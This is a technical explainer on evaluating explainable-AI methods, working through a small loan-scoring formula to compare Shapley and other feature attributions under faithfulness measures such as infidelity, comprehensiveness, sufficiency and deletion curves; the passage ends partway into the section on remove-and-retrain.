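# Evaluating Explainable AI Techniques by Correlation, Completeness and Complexity

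## What correlation, completeness and complexity mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it deals with black-box models, which are trained models, such as large neural networks, whose inner workings a person cannot follow directly. For example, a bank may use a neural network to give each loan application a risk score, even though nobody on its staff can tell from the network's internal numbers why one applicant scored higher than another. An explanation method takes such a model, and often one particular input, and returns an explanation that a person can read, such as a list of weights or a small decision tree.

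Researchers have invented explanation methods faster than they have tested them. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three supported its method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, and one in five ran a study with users. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that different methods can also return conflicting explanations of the same model and input. Anyone given an explanation therefore needs a way to judge it.

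Correlation, completeness and complexity are three criteria for evaluating explanations of a model. Correlation is how well the explanation agrees with what the model does. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for. Complexity is how much a reader must take in and how intricate it is.

### The main forms of explanation

A loan model small enough to fit on one line makes the forms concrete. It has four yes/no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: low income (x1), a missed payment (x2), a short credit history (x3) and a recent move (x4). The risk score is

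f = 4x1 + 3x2 + 2x1x3 + x4

so low income adds 4 points, a missed payment 3 and a recent move 1. A short credit history adds nothing by itself, but it adds 2 points if the applicant also has a low income. Such a joint effect is an interaction. An applicant with all four features scores 10, and an applicant with none scores 0. Nobody needs an explanation method for a formula this short. Its use is that anyone can check an explanation against it, which a real black-box model does not allow.

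A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The attribution for the applicant who scored 10 would have four numbers, one for each feature. For an image classifier, a feature attribution is usually a heatmap laid over the picture. Feature attributions are the most common type of explanation in the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed.

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate the black-box model and used to explain it. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents an early method, Trepan, which queries a neural network and grows a decision tree that approximates the network's answers. A surrogate for the loan model could be g = 5x1 + 3x2 + x4. It leaves out credit history and gives low income 5 points, halfway between the 4 that low income adds in f without a short history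 and the 6 it adds with one. Of the sixteen applicants that four yes/no features allow, the surrogate matches f exactly for the eight without a low income and is off by one point for the other eight.

A rule set is a list of if-then statements. One true rule about the loan model is "if the applicant has a low income and a missed payment, the score is at least 7".

Even in an example this small, the two explanations differ on the three criteria. The rule is correct for every applicant it applies to, while the surrogate is slightly off for half of them, so the rule does better on correlation. But the rule applies to only four of the sixteen applicants, and the surrogate gives a figure for all of them. The share of cases an explanation applies to is its coverage, which is one of several senses of completeness. The criterion of complexity concerns how much work the reader has to do, which is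 checking two conditions for the rule and calculating a weighted sum for the surrogate. Which explanation is better depends on what the reader wants to do with it.

Dembinsky and colleagues also list explanations by example (such as the smallest change to an application that would alter the decision), explanations in terms of higher-level concepts, and explanations in ordinary language.

An attribution for one applicant is a local explanation because it explains a single output. The surrogate g is a global explanation, since it describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. Nauta and colleagues write e(f(x)) for the local explanation that a method e gives of a model f's output on an input x, and e(f) for an explanation of the model as a whole. Most of the methods they review are local. The distinction is not strict, because an analyst can average attributions over thousands of applicants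 to get a global explanation, or fit a surrogate only to inputs near one applicant to get a local one.

### Judging the explanation apart from the model

A loan officer might see that an attribution gives some weight to the recent move and object that moving house has nothing to do with repaying a debt. The officer may well be right, but the objection is to the model rather than the explanation. The formula does add a point for a recent move, so an explanation that hid this would be worse.

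With a real black-box model, the officer has no formula to consult, so a fault in the model is hard to tell apart from a fault in the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels a picture as a bird and a heatmap of the regions that supposedly determined the label. If the heatmap covers the regions a person would look at, the model and the explanation may both be sound, or both may be flawed in ways that together produce a sensible-looking heatmap. If the heatmap covers something odd, either the model relies on the wrong regions and the heatmap shows this accurately, or the model is fine and the heatmap is wrong. A viewer who judges by whether the heatmap looks sensible draws the correct conclusion in only one of these four situations.

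Such a viewer is responding to plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that plausibility is an invalid measure of explainability and that human explanations are not the ground truth for judging a model's. The two large reviews still count plausibility as one desirable quality among several (Nauta and colleagues list it as "Coherence"), but they separate it from whether the explanation is true to the model. This disagreement does not affect the correlation criterion, because on either view looking convincing is no evidence that an explanation agrees with the model.

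An explanation's correctness is also separate from the model's predictive accuracy. If a model gives an applicant the wrong score, an explanation can still correctly describe how the model reached it.

### Where the criteria come from

Cui, Lee and Hsieh (2019) proposed correlation, completeness and complexity as an integrated framework in *An Integrative 3C evaluation framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Americas Conference on Information Systems. According to the abstract, the literature lacked a systematic way to assess XAI techniques. Cui and colleagues surveyed the techniques, applied the framework, and found rule extraction the most advanced and promising method of the time. The abstract doesn't define the three criteria, so working definitions have to come from the wider literature on evaluation, where the ideas are older and have other names.

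The oldest relevant list belongs to rule extraction, the attempt to turn a trained neural network into readable rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) surveyed that field in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, on the ground that neural networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Their framework for judging extracted rules had four criteria, and Zhou (2004), who still called it the prevailing framework nine years later, gives the usual definitions in *Rule Extraction*:

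- Fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same classification.
- Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly.
- Consistency holds if rules from different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule.

Fidelity and accuracy are easy to confuse, and Zhou writes them out side by side. Let N(x) be the network's classification of a test example x, R(x) the classification by the rules, and h(x) the right answer. Then

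fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

If a network classifies 90 of 100 past applicants correctly, rules that copy it in every case have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Changing the rules to correct one of the network's ten mistakes raises accuracy to 91% but lowers fidelity to 99%. The rules now predict better but describe the network less faithfully. Zhou concludes that anyone who extracts rules to understand a network should not evaluate them on accuracy. The three 2019 criteria also leave out accuracy, which is appropriate if the aim is to judge explanations.

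### The same ideas under other names

In two systematic reviews, researchers have since tried to organize the vocabulary. Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, which they call the Co-12. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that each proposed a way to measure explanations without human subjects, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and arranged these under seven desiderata. The names correspond roughly as follows.

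| Criterion | Rule extraction (1995) | Co-12 properties (2022) | Seven desiderata (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Fidelity | Correctness | Fidelity |
| Completeness | Part of fidelity | Completeness | Fidelity; Coverage |
| Complexity | Comprehensibility | Compactness; Covariate complexity | Parsimony |
| Outside the three | Accuracy; Consistency | Consistency; Continuity; Contrastivity; Composition; Confidence; Context; Coherence; Controllability | Plausibility; Continuity; Consistency; Efficiency |

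The correlation row is the most straightforward. Nauta and colleagues describe correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". For example, an attribution that lists only the missed payment as a reason for the loan score contains nothing false, but it omits most of what produced the score.

Papers define completeness differently. Nauta and colleagues distinguish reasoning-completeness, the extent to which an explanation describes the model's internal workings, from output-completeness, the extent to which it covers the model's output. They measure output-completeness by how well the explanation agrees with the model's predictions, which is nearly the same as what Zhou calls fidelity. One paper can therefore report a percentage as a correlation score while another reports the same percentage, computed from the same rules and the same network, as a completeness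 score. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, treat soundness and completeness as two components of correctness, while Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness into fidelity because they doubt that the two can be measured separately. Dembinsky and colleagues use "coverage" more narrowly, to mean whether the method returns an explanation for every case.

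Complexity has two parts in the Co-12. Compactness is the size of the explanation, and covariate complexity is how hard its features are to understand and how intricately they interact. An explanation with three entries is compact, but it is still hard to read if each entry is an obscure combination of account variables. Parsimony, the corresponding desideratum in the later review, covers both parts.

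The word "correlation" also has other meanings. In statistics it usually means the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Researchers use this statistic as one of several ways to measure the correlation criterion. Input features can also be correlated with each other, as low income and missed payments probably are among real borrowers. Such features are usually called collinear. The "feature correlation" that Jin and colleagues discuss measures plausibility, so a high value suggests that people find an explanation convincing, but not whether it agrees with the model.

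The three criteria leave out stability (similar inputs should receive similar explanations), repeatability, plausibility, relevance to the particular user and the amount of computation an explanation requires. They do cover most of the existing measurements. Of the 41 groups of measurements, 18 address fidelity directly and 3 more do so in part. Dembinsky and colleagues advise evaluators who are in doubt to treat fidelity as the most critical property, and they consider parsimony often the most practical. They also report that few of the measurements have a clear threshold for a good explanation.

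### Five attributions for one applicant

The loan applicant with all four features scores 10. An attribution method needs a baseline, a reference input whose values represent absent features. The obvious baseline for this model is an applicant with none of the four features, who scores 0, so the attribution has to account for a difference of 10 points.

The simplest procedure is to remove one feature at a time. Each removal is a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input to see how the output responds. Setting low income to 0 removes its own 4 points and the 2 points of the interaction, so the score drops by 6, from 10 to 4. Removing the missed payment alone lowers the score by 3, the short history by 2, and the recent move by 1. In the order x1 to x4, the attribution by removal is (6, 3, 2, 1). These numbers add up to 12, although there are only 10 points to explain. Removing either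 low income or the short history also removes the 2 points of the interaction, so the procedure counts them twice.

Shapley values avoid the double count. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and SHAP, a well-known attribution method, applies the idea to models. Here the features are the players and the 10 points are the proceeds. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches on the applicant's features one at a time, measuring how much the score rises at each step. This is repeated for every possible order, and a feature's Shapley value is its average rise.

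Four features can be added in 24 orders. A missed payment adds 3 in all of them, and a recent move adds 1. Low income adds 4 if it comes before the short history and 6 if it comes after. Each happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so the average is 5. A short history adds nothing if it comes before low income and 2 if it comes after, so its average is 1. The Shapley attribution is therefore (5, 3, 1, 1), which adds up to 10 because the rises in every order add up to 10.

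The general formula expresses the same average without listing the orders. For n features, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For low income, the four sets that contain the short history have shares of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which make one half, as the count of orders showed.

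The method splits the 2 points from the interaction evenly between low income and short credit history. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from the formula for f, where neither feature produces the 2 points without the other. The Shapley values also depend on the baseline. An applicant whose only feature is a short credit history also scores 0, and using that applicant as the baseline changes the values to (6, 3, 0, 1). The short history now has no share in the score, although the model, the input and the 10 points to explain are the same.

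With the original baseline, five attributions of the same score are available for comparison.

| Attribution | Low income | Missed payment | Short history | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortened | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Halved Shapley | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Misordered | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The shortened version keeps the two largest Shapley values and sets the two small ones to zero, as a designer might do to give the reader less to read. The halved version divides every Shapley value by two. The misordered version is deliberately wrong and gives the largest number to the recent move, even though that move adds only one point to the score.

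## Measuring correlation with the model's behaviour

With a real black-box model, evaluators have no formula to check attributions against. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, points out that evaluation measures usually give only a rough indication of how methods compare, because nobody knows the true attributions.

An evaluator can still run the model on altered inputs. If an attribution assigns 3 of the score's 10 points to a missed payment, removing the missed payment should lower the score by about 3, and the evaluator can check this by running the model again. Most measures of the correlation criterion repeat this test many times and combine the results into one number.

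### Setting up the experiment

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrite eight published measures in a common form, which shows where the measures differ. They call the correlation criterion "faithfulness". In practice, an evaluator must make four decisions.

1. The claim to test. A reader can take the Shapley attribution (5, 3, 1, 1) as a forecast of how far the score falls without each feature, as a ranking of the features, or as a selection of the two that matter most. These readings need different tests.
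2. The baseline. For the loan model it is the applicant with none of the four features. For an image it may be a black picture or a blurred copy, and for a text the evaluator may simply delete words.
3. The perturbations. The evaluator may remove features one at a time, in pairs or in random groups, or add a little noise to all of them.
4. The way of combining the results. Most measures take an average over the perturbations, and some take a Pearson correlation.

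A score means little without these settings. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives them in full for the measures it compares. One measure replaces 50 random subsets, each covering 30% of the features, with the training mean, and another applies 50 random perturbations with a spread of 0.2 standard deviations. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions themselves have meaning only relative to such choices, and ask researchers to report the choices they make.

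Shanklin and colleagues sort the eight measures by whether they test the claim that an attribution predicts changes in the score, that the score depends on the named features, or that the named features are enough to maintain the score. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the input x, with higher values meaning more support for the output being explained. For the loan model that output is a refusal, so the risk score can be used unchanged. "x without S" is the input with the features in the set S removed, and "only S" is the input with all other features removed.

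### Attributions as forecasts of score changes

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a measure that others now call faithfulness correlation. The evaluator fixes a number of features to remove, removes many different sets of that size, and compares the drop in the score with the sum of the attributions in each set:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of [ Σ φ(i) for i in S , s(x) − s(x without S) ]

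Here φ(i) is the attribution of feature i and corr is the Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means that the drop a set of features causes increases roughly linearly with the set's summed attribution.

The loan model has only six pairs of features, so we can try them all. The table gives the actual drop for each pair and the drop that each attribution forecasts. Its last two rows give the faithfulness correlation and the mean squared error of the forecasts.

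| Pair removed | Actual drop | Shapley | Shortened | One-at-a-time | Halved | Misordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| x1, x4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| x2, x3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| x2, x4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| x3, x4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.971 | 0.966 | 0.939 | 0.971 | −0.794 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 11.17 | 14.00 |

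The Pearson correlation exposes the misordered attribution but is much less useful for telling the other four apart. Dropping two features from the Shapley attribution lowers the correlation by only 0.005, and halving every value does not change it, because a Pearson correlation does not depend on scale. Adding a constant to every feature's attribution also has no effect. An attribution of (105, 103, 101, 101) would raise each pair's forecast by 200 and still get 0.971, although the whole score is only 10.

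The one-at-a-time attribution has the lowest correlation of the four, even though it predicts five of the six drops exactly. Its only error is on low income and short history, where it counts the interaction twice. The Shapley attribution gets four of the six drops wrong, but each time by one point in the same direction, and such errors have little effect on a Pearson correlation.

When there are more features, the evaluator has to sample subsets of them. A model with 30 features has over 14 million subsets of nine, and a test that draws only 50 may give a noticeably different value from one that uses them all. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be inaccurate for this reason.

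Replacing the Pearson correlation with a mean squared error makes the size of the attributions count. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, did this to an earlier subset-correlation measure, partly because a squared error is easier to minimise and partly because they wanted to allow more kinds of perturbation than setting features to zero. They call the result infidelity:

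infidelity = average over I of [ I · φ − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]²

The perturbation I lists how much each feature changes, and I · φ multiplies each change by that feature's attribution and adds up the products. For the loan applicant, I is 1 for each removed feature and 0 for the rest, so I · φ is the summed attribution in the table, and the table's last row gives the infidelity. Lower infidelity is better. The formula uses attributions per unit of change, which matters for numeric features. If a debt is 20 thousand above the baseline and accounts for 5 points of the score, its attribution in the formula must be 0.25 points per thousand.

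The halved attribution now scores 11.17 against 0.67 for the original, and the shortened one also falls clearly behind. Shapley and one-at-a-time removal tie, but only because the test used pairs. Removing other numbers of features gives different infidelities for the same two attributions:

| Features removed together | Shapley | One-at-a-time removal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.67 |
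| Three | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| All four | 0 | 4.00 |

Yeh and colleagues prove which explanation has the lowest possible infidelity for several kinds of perturbation. If the perturbations remove single features, it is one-at-a-time removal. If they remove groups of features with a particular weighting by group size, it is Shapley values. For very small changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation approaches the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. If the only perturbation is the full step from the input to the baseline, every attribution that adds up to the difference in score is equally good. The evaluator's choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which explanation scores best.

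In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, the explanation with the lowest infidelity depended on the perturbation. On images of handwritten digits, with perturbations that removed square patches, SHAP had an infidelity of 1.20 and a plain gradient method 2.38, while an explanation they had optimised for square patches had 0.46, as they say one would expect. With the perturbations that suit SHAP, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. The scale of infidelity also varies with the model's output and the perturbation. The gradient method's infidelity was 15.99 on one set of photographs (CIFAR-10) and 0.25 on another (ImageNet), but this difference is not evidence that its explanations were better on ImageNet.

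An experiment with 16 people gives better evidence that infidelity measures something useful. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Participants saw an explanation and had to work out which half the model had used. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three other methods, which is about chance. However, the perturbation in this test removed one half of the image, so it exactly matched the question participants had to answer. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance what the model might be relying on can't choose a perturbation that matches so well.

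### Removing the named features

Many explanations do not forecast amounts. A rationale, for example, is a selection of features without numbers, such as the phrases in a review that led a model to call it positive. One way to test a rationale is to delete it and see whether the model loses confidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, call this comprehensiveness:

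comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

where R is the rationale and s is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Higher is better. A negative value means that the model became more confident without the supposed reasons, which counts against the explanation. On the loan model, which has a score rather than a probability, the pair {x1, x2} has a comprehensiveness of 9, the highest of any pair.

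To apply the measure, the evaluator has to turn the attribution into a rationale by keeping only the k features with the highest values. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the rationales that people marked in each dataset. This discards all the other information in the attribution, and the result depends on k.

Deletion curves avoid a single cut-off. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, delete the pixels of an image in order of importance, plot the model's probability for the original class, and take the area under the curve. A good explanation puts the decisive pixels first, so the probability drops sharply and the area is small. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had earlier done much the same with larger regions of the image, replacing them with random values and averaging the drop.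 The average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = [ 1 / (L + 1) ] × Σ [ s(x) − s(x without the k top-ranked features) ]

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = L, the number of removal steps. When both measures use the same steps and weights, the AOPC is simply the original score minus the deletion area, so they rank explanations identically.

In Shapley order, the loan applicant loses low income, the missed payment, the short history and the recent move in turn. The score goes from 10 to 4, 1, 1 and 0, which are drops of 6, 9, 9 and 10, or 8.5 on average. In the misordered attribution's order the drops are 1, 3, 6 and 10, with an average of 5. (The AOPC formula also counts the undisturbed input, with its drop of zero, which makes the figures 6.8 and 4. Both attributions contain a tie, and these figures break it in the less favourable way.)

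The shortened, halved and one-at-a-time attributions also score 8.5, because deletion depends only on the ranking. Deletion is therefore the wrong test for anyone who intends to use the sizes of the attributions. For this applicant, the AOPC can only range from 5 for the worst order to 8.75 for the best, and a random order averages 6.67. An AOPC therefore needs to be compared with that of a random ordering.

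Samek and colleagues also remove regions in the opposite order, starting with the least relevant, which should keep the score high for as long as possible, and measure the area between the two curves. For the Shapley order the gap in average drop is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5, and for the misordered attribution it is −3.5. They note that this area depends on the classifier and on how well the perturbation removes information, as well as on the heatmap. We can't tell from a poor value alone which of these is at fault.

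Under all of these measures, an explanation gets credit only when the score falls. If removing a feature can also raise the score, an evaluator may prefer the prediction gap on important features, one of the eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse. It adds noise to the top-ranked features and averages the size of the resulting change in the score, whether up or down.

### Keeping only the named features

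The opposite experiment keeps the rationale and removes everything else. DeYoung and colleagues call this measure sufficiency:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when the model is given only the rationale, so a lower value is better, despite the name. For the loan applicant, the score drops from 10 to 7 when the model is given only {x1, x2}, so the sufficiency is 3.

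Insertion curves measure sufficiency, just as deletion curves measure comprehensiveness. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the image, restore the pixels in order of importance, and compute the area under the rising curve. A larger area indicates a better explanation. The prediction gap on unimportant features is a milder test that adds noise to everything outside the top-ranked set and checks that the output hardly changes.

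Deletion and insertion test the same ranking, but they can disagree even about the loan applicant's two least important features. Deletion removes low income before either of them, and without low income a short history adds nothing to the score. It is therefore better to delete the recent move third (an average drop of 8.75 rather than 8.5). In insertion, low income is already back, so restoring the short history adds 2 points and restoring the recent move adds only 1. The short history should then come third (an average score of 7.5 over the four steps rather than 7.25). Neither curve is wrong, because the order of the two features depends on which others are present.

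*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that, for images, sharp heatmaps score better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, because a spread-out heatmap restores more of the secondary information early. It recommends deletion because the early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary one. Both procedures still give the model artificial images that may be unlike any it saw in training, which can affect its answers in ways unrelated to the explanation.

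The results for ERASER show how the two text measures behave. In e-SNLI, one of its datasets, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in four ways: by the model's attention weights, by its gradients, by LIME (which fits a simple model to the original model's answers on perturbed copies of the input), and at random. They averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

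| Ranking of the words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME scores best on both measures, by a wide margin on comprehensiveness. Attention barely beats random numbers on comprehensiveness and does worse than them on sufficiency. The random row is needed to interpret the other scores, because a sufficiency of 0.472 means little until one knows that a random ranking gets 0.487. DeYoung and colleagues offered these measures as a starting point and regarded the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

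### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

Surrogate models and rule sets produce their own outputs, so an evaluator can compare those outputs directly with the black-box model's. For classifications, Zhou's fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. It works for both surrogates and rules, and *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) applies it to a small decision tree.

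For numeric outputs the usual measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. *When stakes are high* (2020) writes it as

R² = 1 − Σ [ g(x) − f(x) ]² / Σ [ f(x) − mean of f ]²

where f is the black-box model and g the surrogate. A perfect copy gets 1. A surrogate that always gave the model's average prediction would get 0, and a worse one would be negative. As with fidelity, the comparison is with the model's predictions and not with the true outcomes.

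The loan surrogate g = 5x1 + 3x2 + x4 is off by one point for the eight low-income applicants, so its squared errors add up to 8. The squared deviations of the model's scores from their mean of 4.5 add up to 148, so R² = 1 − 8/148 = 0.946.

If the bank only cares about refusals, the same surrogate's fidelity depends on the cut-off score. If the bank refuses anyone who scores 7 or more, the surrogate agrees with the model on 15 of the 16 applicants, or 94%. With a cut-off of 6 it agrees on 14, and with a cut-off of 4 on all 16. An error of one point matters only for applicants near the cut-off, so fidelity depends partly on how many applicants score near it. It also depends on how common each decision is. If a model approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95%, even though it explains nothing about how the model decides.

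The choice of cases affects R-squared in a similar way. Among the eight low-income applicants alone, the surrogate's squared errors still sum to 8, but the scores vary much less, so R² falls from 0.946 to 0.714. The lower figure is the relevant one for explaining a low-income applicant's score. Local surrogates should routinely be tested on the cases near the input being explained. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, generates perturbed samples around one input and computes R-squared on those. For global surrogates, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) measures fidelity on test data, which guards against a surrogate that has only memorised the model's answers to its training examples.

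Some evaluators use a Pearson correlation here too. *When stakes are high* reports R-squared alongside the average of Pearson and rank correlations between model and surrogate. Doubling every loan score the surrogate predicts would leave both correlations unchanged, so they can't replace R-squared where the size of the prediction matters.

A surrogate can also match the model's outputs through quite different reasoning. Suppose that, in the bank's test data, the applicants with a missed payment are exactly those who moved recently. The surrogate 4x1 + 2x1x3 + 4x4 would then reproduce every score in the data, with an R-squared of 1, while ignoring missed payments. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on predictions external fidelity, and warns that it does not guarantee fidelity to the model's decision process. *DeforestVis* (2023),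 which explains models through very small decision trees, mentions a partial remedy: comparing where the surrogate and the model draw the boundaries between classes.

### When the measures reverse a ranking

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give opposite rankings of two simple rationales for the loan applicant. Removing low income and the recent move lowers the score by 7, while removing low income and the short history lowers it by 6, so {x1, x4} is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But an applicant with only a low income and a recent move scores 5, a loss of 5, while one with only a low income and a short history scores 6, a loss of 4, so {x1, x3} is better by sufficiency.

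Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if there is some model score, some input and some pair of explanations that the measures rank in opposite orders. One such case is enough, so rank-non-equivalence shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens. Their example covers three measures. The model has four yes/no features and gives the input a score of 20, and removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compute infidelity from these single removals, and the other two measures from the two highest-ranked features.

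| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on one measure. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not unusual.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims. All eight judge an explanation by the model's scores at the original input and at comparison inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. But an explanation can be checked for accuracy only once it is clear what it claims, and its form doesn't settle that. A list of two features can mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to sustain it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to justify the choice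 of claim by how people will use the explanation, as the paper tries to do for credit-denial notices.

The older and more common view is that these measures all capture the same quantity imperfectly, some better than others. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, treat them as estimators of explanation quality and test their reliability. Faithfulness correlation did poorly because its ranking of explanation methods was not resilient to noise. They connect this with earlier findings that such rankings can change when an evaluator masks pixels with black instead of random values. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a similar test by Chan and colleagues, which checks how well a measure separates real explanations from random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better on this test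 than the other measures.

If the measures all captured a single quantity, they should mostly agree on real models, but the evidence is mixed. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how measures ranked explanation methods for models that read documents. AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency agreed strongly, although they belong to three different families, while infidelity agreed with none of the other faithfulness measures. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found less difference between infidelity and faithfulness correlation. It proposes a measure that builds a predictor from the explanation and tests it on fresh data. When methods were compared on the same model and data, this measure's rankings correlated about equally with those of faithfulness correlation (0.45) and infidelity (0.43).

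The strong agreement in *DocXEval* supports the gauge view, or at least suggests that reversals may be uncommon in practice. An explanation that finds the most important features will tend to score well on every metric, as {x1, x2} does for the loan applicant. Infidelity's isolation from the other metrics is hard to explain on either view. It tests the same broad claim as faithfulness correlation, so a difference in claims can't be the whole explanation. Scale is a likely reason, because halving an attribution does not change its faithfulness correlation but multiplies its infidelity, though *DocXEval* does not establish this.

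The gauge view is also right about some errors. An evaluator who samples 50 of 14 million subsets has an inexact estimate of a definite quantity, and more sampling will improve it. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of baseline may sometimes be a measurement question too. But the reversal on the loan model involves no sampling or noise. All four numbers are exact, and refining either measure would not make them agree.

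A loan officer who wants to know which two facts the score depends on most should therefore use comprehensiveness, and one who wants to know which two facts would keep the score high by themselves should use sufficiency. Combining the measures by subtracting the loss from the drop would help neither officer, because {x1, x4} and {x1, x3} both get a value of 2.

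## Checking whether a correlation score can be trusted

The loan formula gives a well-defined score for any combination of features, even one that no real applicant has. A trained network also gives an output for every input, but training has shaped its behaviour only on inputs like its training examples. Removing features makes an input less like those examples. If the network's output then falls, the removed features may have mattered, or the network may handle unfamiliar inputs badly.

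### Inputs unlike the training data

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50, a common image classifier, correctly labelled 76.68% of their ImageNet test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to recognise the object, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

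A ranking unrelated to the model can therefore score very well on a deletion test. Comparing every score with that of a random ranking only partly solves this, because different rankings produce different altered images, and some may disrupt the network's output more than others.

Tabular data has the same problem, but it is harder to see. In the bank data, missed payments and recent moves always coincide, so removing only the missed payment creates a kind of applicant the bank has no example of, one with a recent move and a clean payment record. The removal lowers the score by 3 points if the network has learned the original formula, but leaves it unchanged if the network has learned the substitute 4x1 + 2x1x3 + 4x4, which fits this data equally well. The measured drop is therefore a fact about the bank's particular network. It doesn't show how useful missed payments are for predicting the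 score, and the remedies below tend to confuse the two.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps.

1. Compute an attribution for every input in the training and test sets.
2. In each input, replace the top-ranked share of features with a fixed, uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
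4. Repeat this for several shares (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%), and compare the results with those of a random ranking.

The new network has learned to ignore the fill value, so a drop in its accuracy should reflect lost information. A sharper drop counts as evidence of a better explanation.

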